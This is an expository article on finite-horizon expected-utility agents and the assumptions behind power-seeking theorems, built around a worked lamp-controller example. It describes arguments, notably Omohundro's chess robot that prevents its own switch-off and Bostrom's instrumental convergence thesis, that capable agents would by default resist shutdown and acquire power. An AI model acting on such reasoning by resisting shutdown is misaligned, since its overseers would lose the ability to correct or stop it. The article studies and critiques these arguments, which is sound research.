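# Expected-Utility Agents with Finite Actions, Observations and Horizon, and What Power-Seeking Theorems Assume About Them

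## What the model is and what it is used to predict

An expected-utility agent with finite actions, observations and horizon is a mathematical model of something that acts to bring about what it prefers. The interaction lasts for a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite list and then makes an observation, which also comes from a finite list. The agent follows a way of behaving that gives the best results on average, judged by its own standard. Economists and philosophers have long used such models to work out how people ought to choose. Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence use them to predict what a capable machine with unknown goals would do, and in particular whether it would resist shutdown.

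The horizon is the number of steps. An observation history is the complete sequence of observations from the first step to the last, and an action-observation history also includes the agent's actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it might have seen so far. An outcome is whatever the agent has preferences about, which in the main version of the model is a complete observation history.

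The environment may involve chance, so the same policy can lead to different outcomes. Each policy therefore determines a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. The agent picks a policy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

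In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The possible outcomes are getting wet (utility 0), staying dry but encumbered by the umbrella (5), and staying dry with free hands (10). Leaving the umbrella at home gives the lottery (0.6, 0, 0.4), a vector listing the probability of each outcome. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella gives (0, 1, 0) and an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. When chance affects the outcome, a ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the best choice, because the sizes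 of the gaps between utilities also matter.

Expected utility theory can serve as advice, as a description of how people choose, or as a way to predict choices. It predicts human choices badly in many situations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not settle whether people should follow it. Someone using the theory to predict what a machine will do cannot rely on that defence and needs some reason to think that the machine behaves like the model.

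### The lamp example

One example is a small controller with two buttons (action 1 and action 2), a lamp, and a light sensor that reads 0 when the lamp is dark and 1 when it is lit. The horizon is three steps. At each step the controller presses a button and then reads the sensor.

At the first step, action 1 is shutdown. It disconnects the buttons from the lamp, which stays dark, so the observation history is 000 whatever the controller presses next. Action 2 lights the lamp, making the first observation 1, and leaves the buttons working. After that, action 1 makes the next observation 0 and action 2 makes it 1, so the controller's two remaining choices can produce any of the histories 100, 101, 110 and 111.

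Nothing in this example depends on chance, so unless the controller picks its actions at random, each policy's lottery puts probability 1 on a single history. An action's option set is the set of lotteries still available after that action. It has one member for shutdown and four for action 2.

Formally, the controller keeps pressing buttons after shutdown. It can do so in four ways, which produce four different action-observation histories with the same observations. Shutdown in this model therefore means only that the controller loses influence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) builds a closely related model and treats an agent's destruction in much the same way. After it is destroyed, the agent's only strategy is "do nothing", and only one lottery remains.

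Whether the controller shuts itself down depends on its utility function. The table gives the scores of the five reachable histories under three simple utility functions.

| Observation history | First action that leads to it | Number of lit steps | Number of dark steps | 1 if the lamp ends dark, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 (shutdown) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
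| 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A controller that scores lit steps presses 2 and keeps pressing it. One that scores dark steps shuts down at once. If all that matters is that the lamp ends dark, either first action will do, since 000, 100 and 110 tie for best. (The strings 001, 010 and 011 cannot occur. A utility function assigns numbers to them as well, but those numbers never affect the choice.)

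### Predicting the first action without knowing the goal

Suppose an observer knows exactly how the buttons, lamp and sensor work, and knows that the controller maximises expected utility, but does not know its utility function. Can the observer say which first action the controller will probably take?

Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, described the general version of this question in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Given a wide range of goals, one would think that dying is not the best way to pursue most of them. Turner wanted to know whether that is formally true and, if so, under what conditions.

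The hunch is plausible because action 2 leaves four histories open and shutdown leaves one, so a controller that presses 2 has more histories to choose from. But "probably" requires a probability, and the example doesn't supply one. The lamp is deterministic, and an observer's ignorance of the utility function doesn't by itself provide a probability distribution over utility functions. The hunch also fails for some goals. The controller that scores dark steps is one exception, and Turner gave a more direct one on AXRP, a goal that gives one unit of reward for dying and zero for everything else.

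People care about the answer because it supplies a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk, that agents with most possible goals tend by default to seek power. Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and staying switched on is the simplest case. According to Tarsney, the argument also requires that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained this tendency out of it, and that a system with superhuman abilities that values power would be a grave danger to humanity. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves. A theorem about the lamp, or about anything like it, bears only on the premise about default tendencies.

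### From lotteries to theorems about power

The numerical side of the model goes back to 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure preferences by offering people lotteries. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can offer them a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. If they take the coffee, they place it nearer to tea than to milk. To get a number, we vary the chance of tea until they are indifferent between the coffee and the gamble. If that happens at a 70% chance of tea, coffee is 0.7 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also stated the conditions on preferences, now known as their axioms, under which such numbers exist.

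They were writing about economic choice. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the same framework to artificial intelligence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The running example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that lets this happen. It will therefore act to prevent being switched off, without anyone having to program in a fear of death.

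Omohundro used expected utility in two ways. In the chess example, he went from a utility function to a prediction. He also argued that advanced systems will come to have utility functions, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, and a system able to examine and rewrite itself will remove the inconsistencies. His illustration is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles without ending up better off. One can accept the step in the chess example and reject the argument about self-improvement. The lamp controller does not depend on that argument, because the example stipulates that it maximises expected utility.

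The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Bostrom presented the thesis as a way to predict some of what an agent will do even when we know almost nothing about its final goals, which might be as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

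He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing prevents trouble that would interfere with most other things they want. The agent in the formal model also has no urges and only compares averages.

Bostrom warned that convergent reasons let us predict that an agent will pursue certain intermediate goals, but not which particular actions it will take, since a very intelligent agent may find means that nobody else has thought of. We can predict a particular action in the lamp example because whoever builds the model lists every action in advance. Nobody has such a list for a real environment, so the reliability of the model's predictions there depends on how well the modeller's list matches the actions the agent could take.

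Omohundro's "almost all goals" and Bostrom's "wide range" are informal quantities. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace them with definitions. They were also addressing sceptics who regard talk of power-hungry machines as a projection of human psychology. Their setting was the Markov decision process, a model in which the agent always sees the complete state of its world. The chances of the next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action, and a reward function assigns each state a number. They used the optimal policy, the one that collects the most reward over time, to represent a highly intelligent agent, and said that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. They noted that an observer might not know the reward function, either because engineers may know where a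 system will operate but not the exact form of its reward, or because someone may be reasoning about future systems whose details do not exist yet.

A power-seeking theorem is a proof that, in a stated sense, most goals favour actions that keep more options open, and theirs is the best known. Among the others, Tarsney mentions a 2016 result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares about an agent that allocates resources among separate regions of its world, under specific rules for how each region changes and what it yields.

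In 2021 Turner realised that the proofs did not need a Markov decision process. A year earlier he had expected any generalisation to be very hard, but he worked out the basics in a half-hour conversation with John Wentworth. The proofs need an agent that considers finite sets of lotteries over outcomes, gives each outcome a real-valued utility and maximises expected utility. The agent does not have to see the whole state of its world, and its utility does not have to be a sum of rewards. The model in which an agent acts, observes and scores complete observation histories comes from this generalisation, and the lamp is a small example of that model.

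Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume too much about the agent's goals, in particular that the agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees and an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes. The objection is fair against the theorem for Markov decision processes but much weaker against the version with lotteries, which also drops that assumption.

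The 2021 work also assumed that agents maximise reward. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that trained agents may fall far short of this, and studied decision rules weaker than maximisation. In May 2023, Turner described the 2021 work as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend. By then he thought it was a mistake to treat the reward functions used in training as goals, or to treat real systems as optimal.

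### The choices a model-builder makes

Someone who wants to prove or judge a power-seeking result has to make a series of choices, each of which depends partly on the earlier ones.

1. The environment comes first: which actions and observations there are, how many steps the interaction lasts, and how each observation depends on what has gone before. Once the builder has settled these, every policy has its lottery.
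2. Next the builder needs a reason to use expected utility at all. The usual one starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. The utility function has to score something. Complete observation histories are one candidate, action-observation histories and single states are others. In the lamp example this choice decides whether the four ways of pressing buttons after shutdown make one outcome or four.
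4. "Most goals" needs a meaning. Even the lamp has infinitely many utility functions, so the builder must say which ones to compare with which before there is anything to count.
5. The lamp always obeys its buttons, but a lamp with a loose wire would not. If outcomes depend on chance, the builder has to check whether the comparison between option sets still goes through.
6. A count of utility functions is not yet a forecast. To get from one to the other, the builder must say how likely an actual agent is to have each of them.
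7. Exact maximisation is a strong demand, and the builder may replace it with a weaker rule, such as usually picking a good option or picking whatever training has reinforced.
8. Last comes the system that the model is meant to describe. The builder has to say what in that system plays the part of the utility function, and what evidence would show that it does not behave like the model.

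## Describing the environment and turning each policy into a lottery

The model has a finite set A of actions, a finite set O of observations and a horizon T. For the lamp, A contains the two buttons, O contains the readings 0 and 1, and T is 3. The environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation, which may depend on all earlier observations and all actions so far, including the one just taken. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, which may depend on all earlier actions and observations. A deterministic policy always gives one action probability 1.

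*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same set-up, except that the agent also receives a reward at each step and there is no last step. Because μ can depend on the entire past, the set-up includes Markov decision processes as a special case.

With a horizon of 3, the probability of the action-observation history a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃o₃ is

π(a₁) × μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × π(a₃ | a₁o₁a₂o₂) × μ(o₃ | a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃)

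where the vertical bar means "given". The agent and the environment take turns, and the formula multiplies the probabilities of what each does on its turn. Every further step adds one π factor and one μ factor. To get the probability of an observation history such as 101, we add up the probabilities of all the action-observation histories that contain those observations. Doing this for every observation history gives the policy's lottery.

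For the lamp, the lottery is a vector with 2³ = 8 entries, listed in the order 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111. If the controller presses 2, then 1, then 2, the history is certain to be 101, so the lottery is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). In a deterministic environment, every deterministic policy has a lottery with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

### Counting the lamp's policies

Strictly, a policy specifies an action for every action-observation history that might precede a press. The lamp has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 such histories, so there are 2²¹ (about two million) deterministic policies. But a deterministic controller's past actions follow from its policy and its past observations, so we can consider only policies that depend on observations alone without excluding any possible behavior. The controller has no readings before the first press, one before the second (0 or 1) and two before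 the third (00, 01, 10 or 11). With two possible actions in each of these seven situations, there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

These 128 policies produce only five distinct lotteries. The 64 that press 1 first all produce 000. To produce 101, a policy must press 2 at the start, 1 after seeing 1, and 2 after seeing 10. Its instructions for the other four situations have no effect, so 2⁴ = 16 policies produce 101. Likewise, 100, 110 and 111 each come from 16 policies.

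A controller that picked one of the 128 policies at random would therefore shut down half the time, even though shutdown leads to only one of the five lotteries. An expected-utility agent compares lotteries, so the number of policies that lead to each one doesn't affect its choice. Showing that staying switched on is the usual choice requires counting something other than policies.

### A lamp with a loose wire

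Suppose that pressing 2 lights the lamp with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it dark. Pressing 1 still always makes it dark, and shutdown works as before. Consider the policy of pressing 2 until the lamp first lights, and pressing 1 from then on.

The first press lights the lamp with probability 0.9, and the controller then keeps it dark, which gives the history 100. With probability 0.1 the first press fails and the controller tries again. The second press succeeds with probability 0.9, so the history 010 has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The history 001 has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and 000, where all three presses fail, has probability 0.001. The lottery is (0.001, 0.009, 0.09, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0).

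With the loose wire, more of the policies also lead to different lotteries. After the first observation, the controller can press 1 and then either button, or press 2 and choose a button for each of the two possible readings, which gives 2 + 4 = 6 ways to continue. It needs one for the case where the first press worked and one for the case where it failed, so action 2 now has 6 × 6 = 36 lotteries in its option set, while shutdown still has one. A later section covers how chance affects the comparison between option sets.

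### Finding the best policy by backward induction

Here is an invented utility function for the controller with the loose wire.

| Observation history | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

We could find the best policy by computing the expected utility of every policy, but backward induction is quicker. It starts with the last press and works back to the first.

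Suppose the controller pressed 2 at the start and has since seen 11. Pressing 1 now makes the history 110, with utility 1. Pressing 2 gives 111 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1, for an expected utility of 5.5, so the controller should press 2. We record 5.5 as the value of having seen 11 and do the same for the other possible pairs of readings. We then use these values in place of utilities to work out the second press, and use the values from the second press to work out the first.

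| Seen so far | Value of pressing 1 | Value of pressing 2 | Better press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3 | 2 |
| 01 | 4 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | 1 |
| 00 | 5 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 9.3 = 5.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 5 (shutdown) | 0.9 × 9.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.87 | 2 |

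The controller should press 2. If the lamp lights, the controller should press 1 and then 2 to try for 101. If the lamp stays dark, the controller should leave it dark. This policy gives 101 with probability 0.81, 100 with probability 0.09 and 000 with probability 0.1, and its expected utility is again 8.1 + 0.27 + 0.5 = 8.87.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the procedure as a single expression that alternates between maximising over actions and summing over observations. They score histories by total reward. With an arbitrary utility function u and a horizon of 3, the expression becomes

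max over a₁ of Σ over o₁ of max over a₂ of Σ over o₂ of max over a₃ of Σ over o₃ of μ(o₁ | a₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × μ(o₃ | a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃) × u(o₁o₂o₃).

Backward induction works because the controller's choice after seeing 10 doesn't affect what happens after it sees 11. Expected utility is a sum over histories, so we can maximize each part of the sum separately. With ten steps, a lamp of this kind would have 2¹⁰²³ policies that can depend on observations, but backward induction needs only 1,023 comparisons.

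This is also why power-seeking theorems compare option sets. In a decision tree, as Tarsney notes, an expected-utility maximiser ranks the available branches by the best lottery each contains. The ranking doesn't depend on which other branches are available or on what the agent did earlier. So to predict the first press, we only need to compare the best lottery in each of the two option sets.

### Why randomising doesn't help

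A controller could also toss a coin. If it shuts down on heads and aims for 101 on tails, then with a sound wire its lottery is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0). By varying the odds at each press, it can produce any weighted average of the five deterministic lotteries. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the five. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and that of three points that don't lie on a line is a filled triangle. (With the loose wire, a controller that randomises must remember its own presses, because a dark lamp doesn't reveal whether it has shut itself down.)

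The expected utility of a weighted average of lotteries is the same weighted average of their expected utilities. In the invented table, 000 has utility 5 and 101 has utility 10, so the coin toss has expected utility 7.5. An average can't exceed the largest number being averaged, so no randomised policy does better than the best deterministic one. A randomised policy can do equally well by mixing deterministic policies that tie for best.

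### What finiteness secures

Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, at least one has the highest expected utility. The outcomes are also finite in number, so every utility function has a largest and a smallest value, and we can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 without changing any choice. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to reassign eight different utilities to the lamp's eight histories, so a claim about "most" of these reassignments has a plain meaning.

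With an infinite horizon, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which it takes action 1, and nothing if it never takes that action. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is best. With a finite horizon T, the best policy is to wait until step T and then take action 1.

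To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. The waiting game breaks this rule because the history in which the agent never takes action 1 has utility 0, while histories that match it for a million steps can have utility close to 1. When utility is continuous, an optimal policy exists even for an infinite horizon. A weighted sum of bounded rewards is continuous if the weights on later rewards shrink fast enough to have a finite total.

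A fixed last step prevents the agent from becoming time-inconsistent, meaning that it abandons its own earlier plans. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that this happens when the horizon moves forward with the agent. In the waiting game, an agent that always looks three steps ahead plans to take action 1 at the end of its window. The window then moves, the agent postpones again, and it ends up with nothing.

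Infinitely many outcomes also allow unbounded utilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands tails, a lamp flashes once per toss, and n flashes have utility 2ⁿ. The chance of exactly n flashes is 1/2ⁿ, so each number of flashes adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Any policy with a nonzero chance of starting this game also has infinite expected utility, provided its other outcomes aren't unboundedly bad, so the model can't rank one such policy above another.

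### AIXI and probabilities that don't add up to 1

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The agent considers a large class of environments that computer programs can generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. Some of these programs stop producing observations partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. A distribution that allows this is called a semimeasure.

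Suppose that after some history, a 0 has probability 0.5 and a 1 has probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies and the interaction ends there. The agent then needs utilities for unfinished histories as well as complete ones. Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. In that case, the agent considers every way of distributing it among complete histories and evaluates each policy by the worst case.

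Whether a gap means death or ignorance can reverse what an agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. If a gap means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the worst case under ignorance is better than death here, because the lowest reward this environment ever gives is 1. Under ignorance, an agent that always takes action 2 can count on at least 1 at every step, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at each step for as long as the predictions last, worth another 1/3. The total is 4/3, so always taking action 2 is now the better choice.

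Assigning death a reward of zero can also bias an agent's choices. Earlier work cited by Wyeth and Hutter found that agents whose rewards are all negative will seek death, since zero is the best they can get. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gaps coincide with a real chance of dying, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst.

The problem doesn't arise for the lamp, because its controller keeps pressing the buttons after shutdown, though they no longer do anything. The history is therefore always complete, and 000 has a utility like any other.

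### Whose probabilities, and whose goals?

The procedure assumes that the agent knows μ. An agent that is unsure which environment it faces can still use the procedure if it assigns a probability to each candidate. Suppose the controller thinks that a sound wire and a loose one are equally likely. Its first press of button 2 then lights the lamp with probability 0.95. If the lamp stays dark, the wire must be loose, and the next press works with probability 0.9. If the lamp lights, the probability of a sound wire rises to about 0.53, and the next press works with probability about 0.953. The mixture of the two environments is itself an environment, so the history formula applies to it unchanged.

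According to Meulemans and colleagues, such an agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. But three steps leave little time for convergence, and the agent chooses by its own probabilities even when they are inaccurate. An observer who computes the lotteries from the real wiring may therefore predict the wrong press.

Some agents may have no sensible probabilities for the candidates. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning agent built for this situation. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best expected value under the least favourable hypothesis. On simple problems with finitely many outcomes, its worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward was smaller than that of standard learners.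 When each hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution and the agent has weights for all of them, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Under such a rule, a policy no longer has a single lottery, and randomising can help. Suppose a controller is meant to light the lamp but has no information about whether someone has swapped the buttons. Pressing either button fails in the worst case, but choosing a button by coin toss lights the lamp with probability 0.5 however the buttons are wired.

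The procedure also assumes that the utility function doesn't change. Suppose the controller now scores lit steps, but an engineer will make it score dark steps after the first press. If it presses 2, it will then press 1 twice and produce the history 100. We can still use backward induction if we predict the later presses from the later goal and score the resulting history by the present one. But action 2 now leads to one history instead of four, no more than shutdown does, even though the buttons still work.

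### Environments that predict the policy

In the history formula, μ depends on the agent's past actions but never on π itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption dualism. The environment can respond to what the agent does, but not to anything else about it, such as its program or plans. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. The assumption is accurate for a program playing chess, but it fails if someone can read the program and act on what they expect it to do.

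The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. An open box holds a thousand dollars. The agent may take the closed box alone or both. To compute a lottery, we need the probability that the closed box is full, given each action. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the prediction and favours taking one box. Causal decision theory uses the same probability for both actions, because the action can't change a prediction already made, and favours taking both. Everitt and colleagues observe that either way of assigning the probabilities fits the ordinary formula, but the formula doesn't determine which to pick.

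In another version, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. An evidential agent refuses to look, because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case, Pay for Ignorance, in which an agent can give up paperclips to keep that kind of ignorance. The agent, Sia, values only paperclips, and values each one equally. At stage 1 Sia can give away 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 it can give away one or none. The day before, the experimenters analysed Sia's program and awarded it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would give one away at stage 2. They tell Sia what they predicted if it keeps the 90 paperclips at stage 1, but not if it gives them away. Their predictions are never wrong, and Sia knows all this. The table gives Sia's net gain.

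| Paid at stage 1 | Paid at stage 2 | Prediction: Sia pays at stage 2 | Prediction: Sia doesn't pay at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 9 | −91 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −90 |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Since the predictions are accurate, the four plans lead to 9, −90, 99 and 0 paperclips, from top to bottom. The best plan is to keep the 90 and then pay the 1.

Gallow supposes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, though a similar case would work for causal decision theory. If Sia keeps the 90 paperclips, it learns the prediction. Whatever it learns, it will be one paperclip better off by not paying, so it won't pay, and it ends up with 0. If it gives up the 90 and stays ignorant, paying at stage 2 is good evidence that it received the award, so it pays and ends up with 9. Sia will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid information if it is a sophisticated chooser, meaning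 an agent that reasons backwards and treats its later choices as facts to predict.

A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even when departing from it would later have higher expected utility. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, pays the 1 and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, behaves the same way.

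In the main model the two kinds of chooser never differ in this way. If a plan includes a poor choice at some point that the agent might reach, replacing that choice leaves every other branch as it was and raises the expected utility of the whole plan. The best plan therefore includes no such choice. This argument fails in Pay for Ignorance because changing Sia's choice at stage 2 also changes what the experimenters predicted the day before.

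Training doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn each action's value from experience in environments that respond to the policy. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The best policy may not have this property. Aryal and colleagues list everyday situations with a similar structure, such as a self-driving car sharing the road with human drivers who anticipate its behavior.

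Gallow also asks whether resolute and sophisticated agents with random desires would keep their options open. In a game called Take or Wait, Sia can each day either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. A resolute Sia will probably wait on the first day, because nearly all plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia will probably wait because it compares the first prize with the best of all the others. Gallow sees no reason to expect the two tendencies to be equally strong in general. But in this game nobody predicts Sia's policy and its desires stay fixed, so with the same desires and no ties, both kinds of agent make the same choice on the first day.

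## Justifying expected utility from preferences between lotteries

The controller with the loose wire compared policies by their average utility. An agent could instead judge each policy by its worst outcome or its most likely one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a reason to favour averages. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy their four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries as if it had given every outcome a number and compared their averages.

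### The four axioms

We write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M. If L ≽ M and M ≽ L, the agent is indifferent between them, written L ~ M. The mixture αL + (1 − α)N gives the agent L with probability α and N otherwise.

The table gives the axioms in the form that Thornley (2023) uses in *There are no coherence theorems*. They apply to all lotteries L, M and N, and α and β are strictly between 0 and 1.

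| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | The comparisons line up in a single order. |
| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M for some α, and M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N for some β | A small enough risk of something worse doesn't spoil a better lottery, and a small enough chance of something better doesn't rescue a worse one. |
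| Independence | If L ≻ M, then αL + (1 − α)N ≻ αM + (1 − α)N for every α | Adding the same chance of the same third lottery to both sides doesn't change the preference. |

Together, the axioms also imply a version of independence for indifference. If L ~ M, the agent is indifferent to replacing L with M in a mixture.

### Building the utility function

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity imply that the agent can rank them, so there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and we can give every outcome the same utility. Otherwise, let G(α) be the gamble that gives b with probability α and w with probability 1 − α. The proof works by comparing all other outcomes and lotteries with these gambles.

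A higher chance of b makes a gamble better. Suppose α > β. The agent prefers b to w, so by independence it prefers G(α) to w. We can turn G(α) into G(β) by replacing it with w with probability 1 − β/α. Since w is worse than G(α), independence implies that the agent prefers G(α) to G(β).

Suppose an outcome x ranks strictly between b and w. G(1) is better than x and G(0) is worse, so there is a switching point u(x) between 0 and 1, below which the gamble is worse than x and above which it is better. If the agent preferred the gamble at u(x), then by continuity it would still prefer the gamble with a slightly lower chance of b, so the switch would have come earlier. If it preferred x, it would still prefer x when the chance of b was slightly higher, so the switch would come later. By completeness, the agent must therefore be indifferent at u(x), which means x ~ G(u(x)). We set u(b) = 1 and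 u(w) = 0.

Finally, take a lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Replace each xᵢ with the gamble G(u(xᵢ)). The agent is indifferent to every replacement, and at the end only b and w are left. The total probability of b is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a gamble whose chance of b equals its expected utility. Since a higher chance of b is better, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

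Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, proved both directions in Isabelle, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Their theorem covers any finite, non-empty set of outcomes, and their proof also compares lotteries with mixtures of a best and a worst outcome. Their continuity axiom directly assumes that if L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M, so they don't need the argument about the switching point.

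### A calibration with numbers

Suppose we don't know the utilities of the controller with the loose wire, but we can ask it to choose between lotteries. We assign utility 1 to its best history, 101, and utility 0 to its worst, 001. To find u(000), we offer it a choice between 000 for certain and a gamble between 101 and 001. It takes the gamble when the chance of 101 is 0.75 or 0.6, and refuses when the chance is 0.25 or 0.4. If we keep narrowing the gap, we find that it switches at 0.5, so u(000) = 0.5. If each question halved the interval, ten questions would locate the switch to within about a thousandth. The same procedure gives u(100) = 0.3.

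Consider the policy that gives 101 with probability 0.81, 100 with probability 0.09 and 000 with probability 0.1. We replace 100 with a 0.3 chance of 101, and 000 with a 0.5 chance of 101. The total chance of 101 is then 0.81 + 0.027 + 0.05 = 0.887. Shutdown is equivalent to only a 0.5 chance of 101, so the controller should press 2. The numbers 0.887 and 0.5 are the earlier values of 8.87 and 5 divided by ten.

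None of the controller's policies could produce the gambles in these questions. After pressing 2, for example, it can't ensure that the history will be either 101 or 001. The axioms concern preferences between all lotteries, including those no policy could produce, so someone who only watches the controller press buttons may not be able to work out its utilities.

### What the numbers mean

The scale from 0 to 1 was a convention. Suppose that another function v also represents the agent's preferences by expected utility. Since the agent is indifferent between x and G(u(x)), v must give them the same expected value:

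v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))u(x).

So v is a positive multiple of u plus a constant. Any such change preserves the ranking of lotteries, because it multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, or to call an outcome with utility 10 twice as good as one with utility 5. Ratios between gaps are meaningful, though. On the controller's original scale, the gap from 100 to 000 is 2 and the gap from 000 to 101 is 5, and the ratio of these gaps is the same on every permissible scale. Squaring the utilities would keep the ranking of histories but change these ratios. After squaring, 000 would have utility 25 and an even gamble on 101 and 001 would have expected utility 50, although the controller was indifferent between them.

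### Preferences that break the axioms

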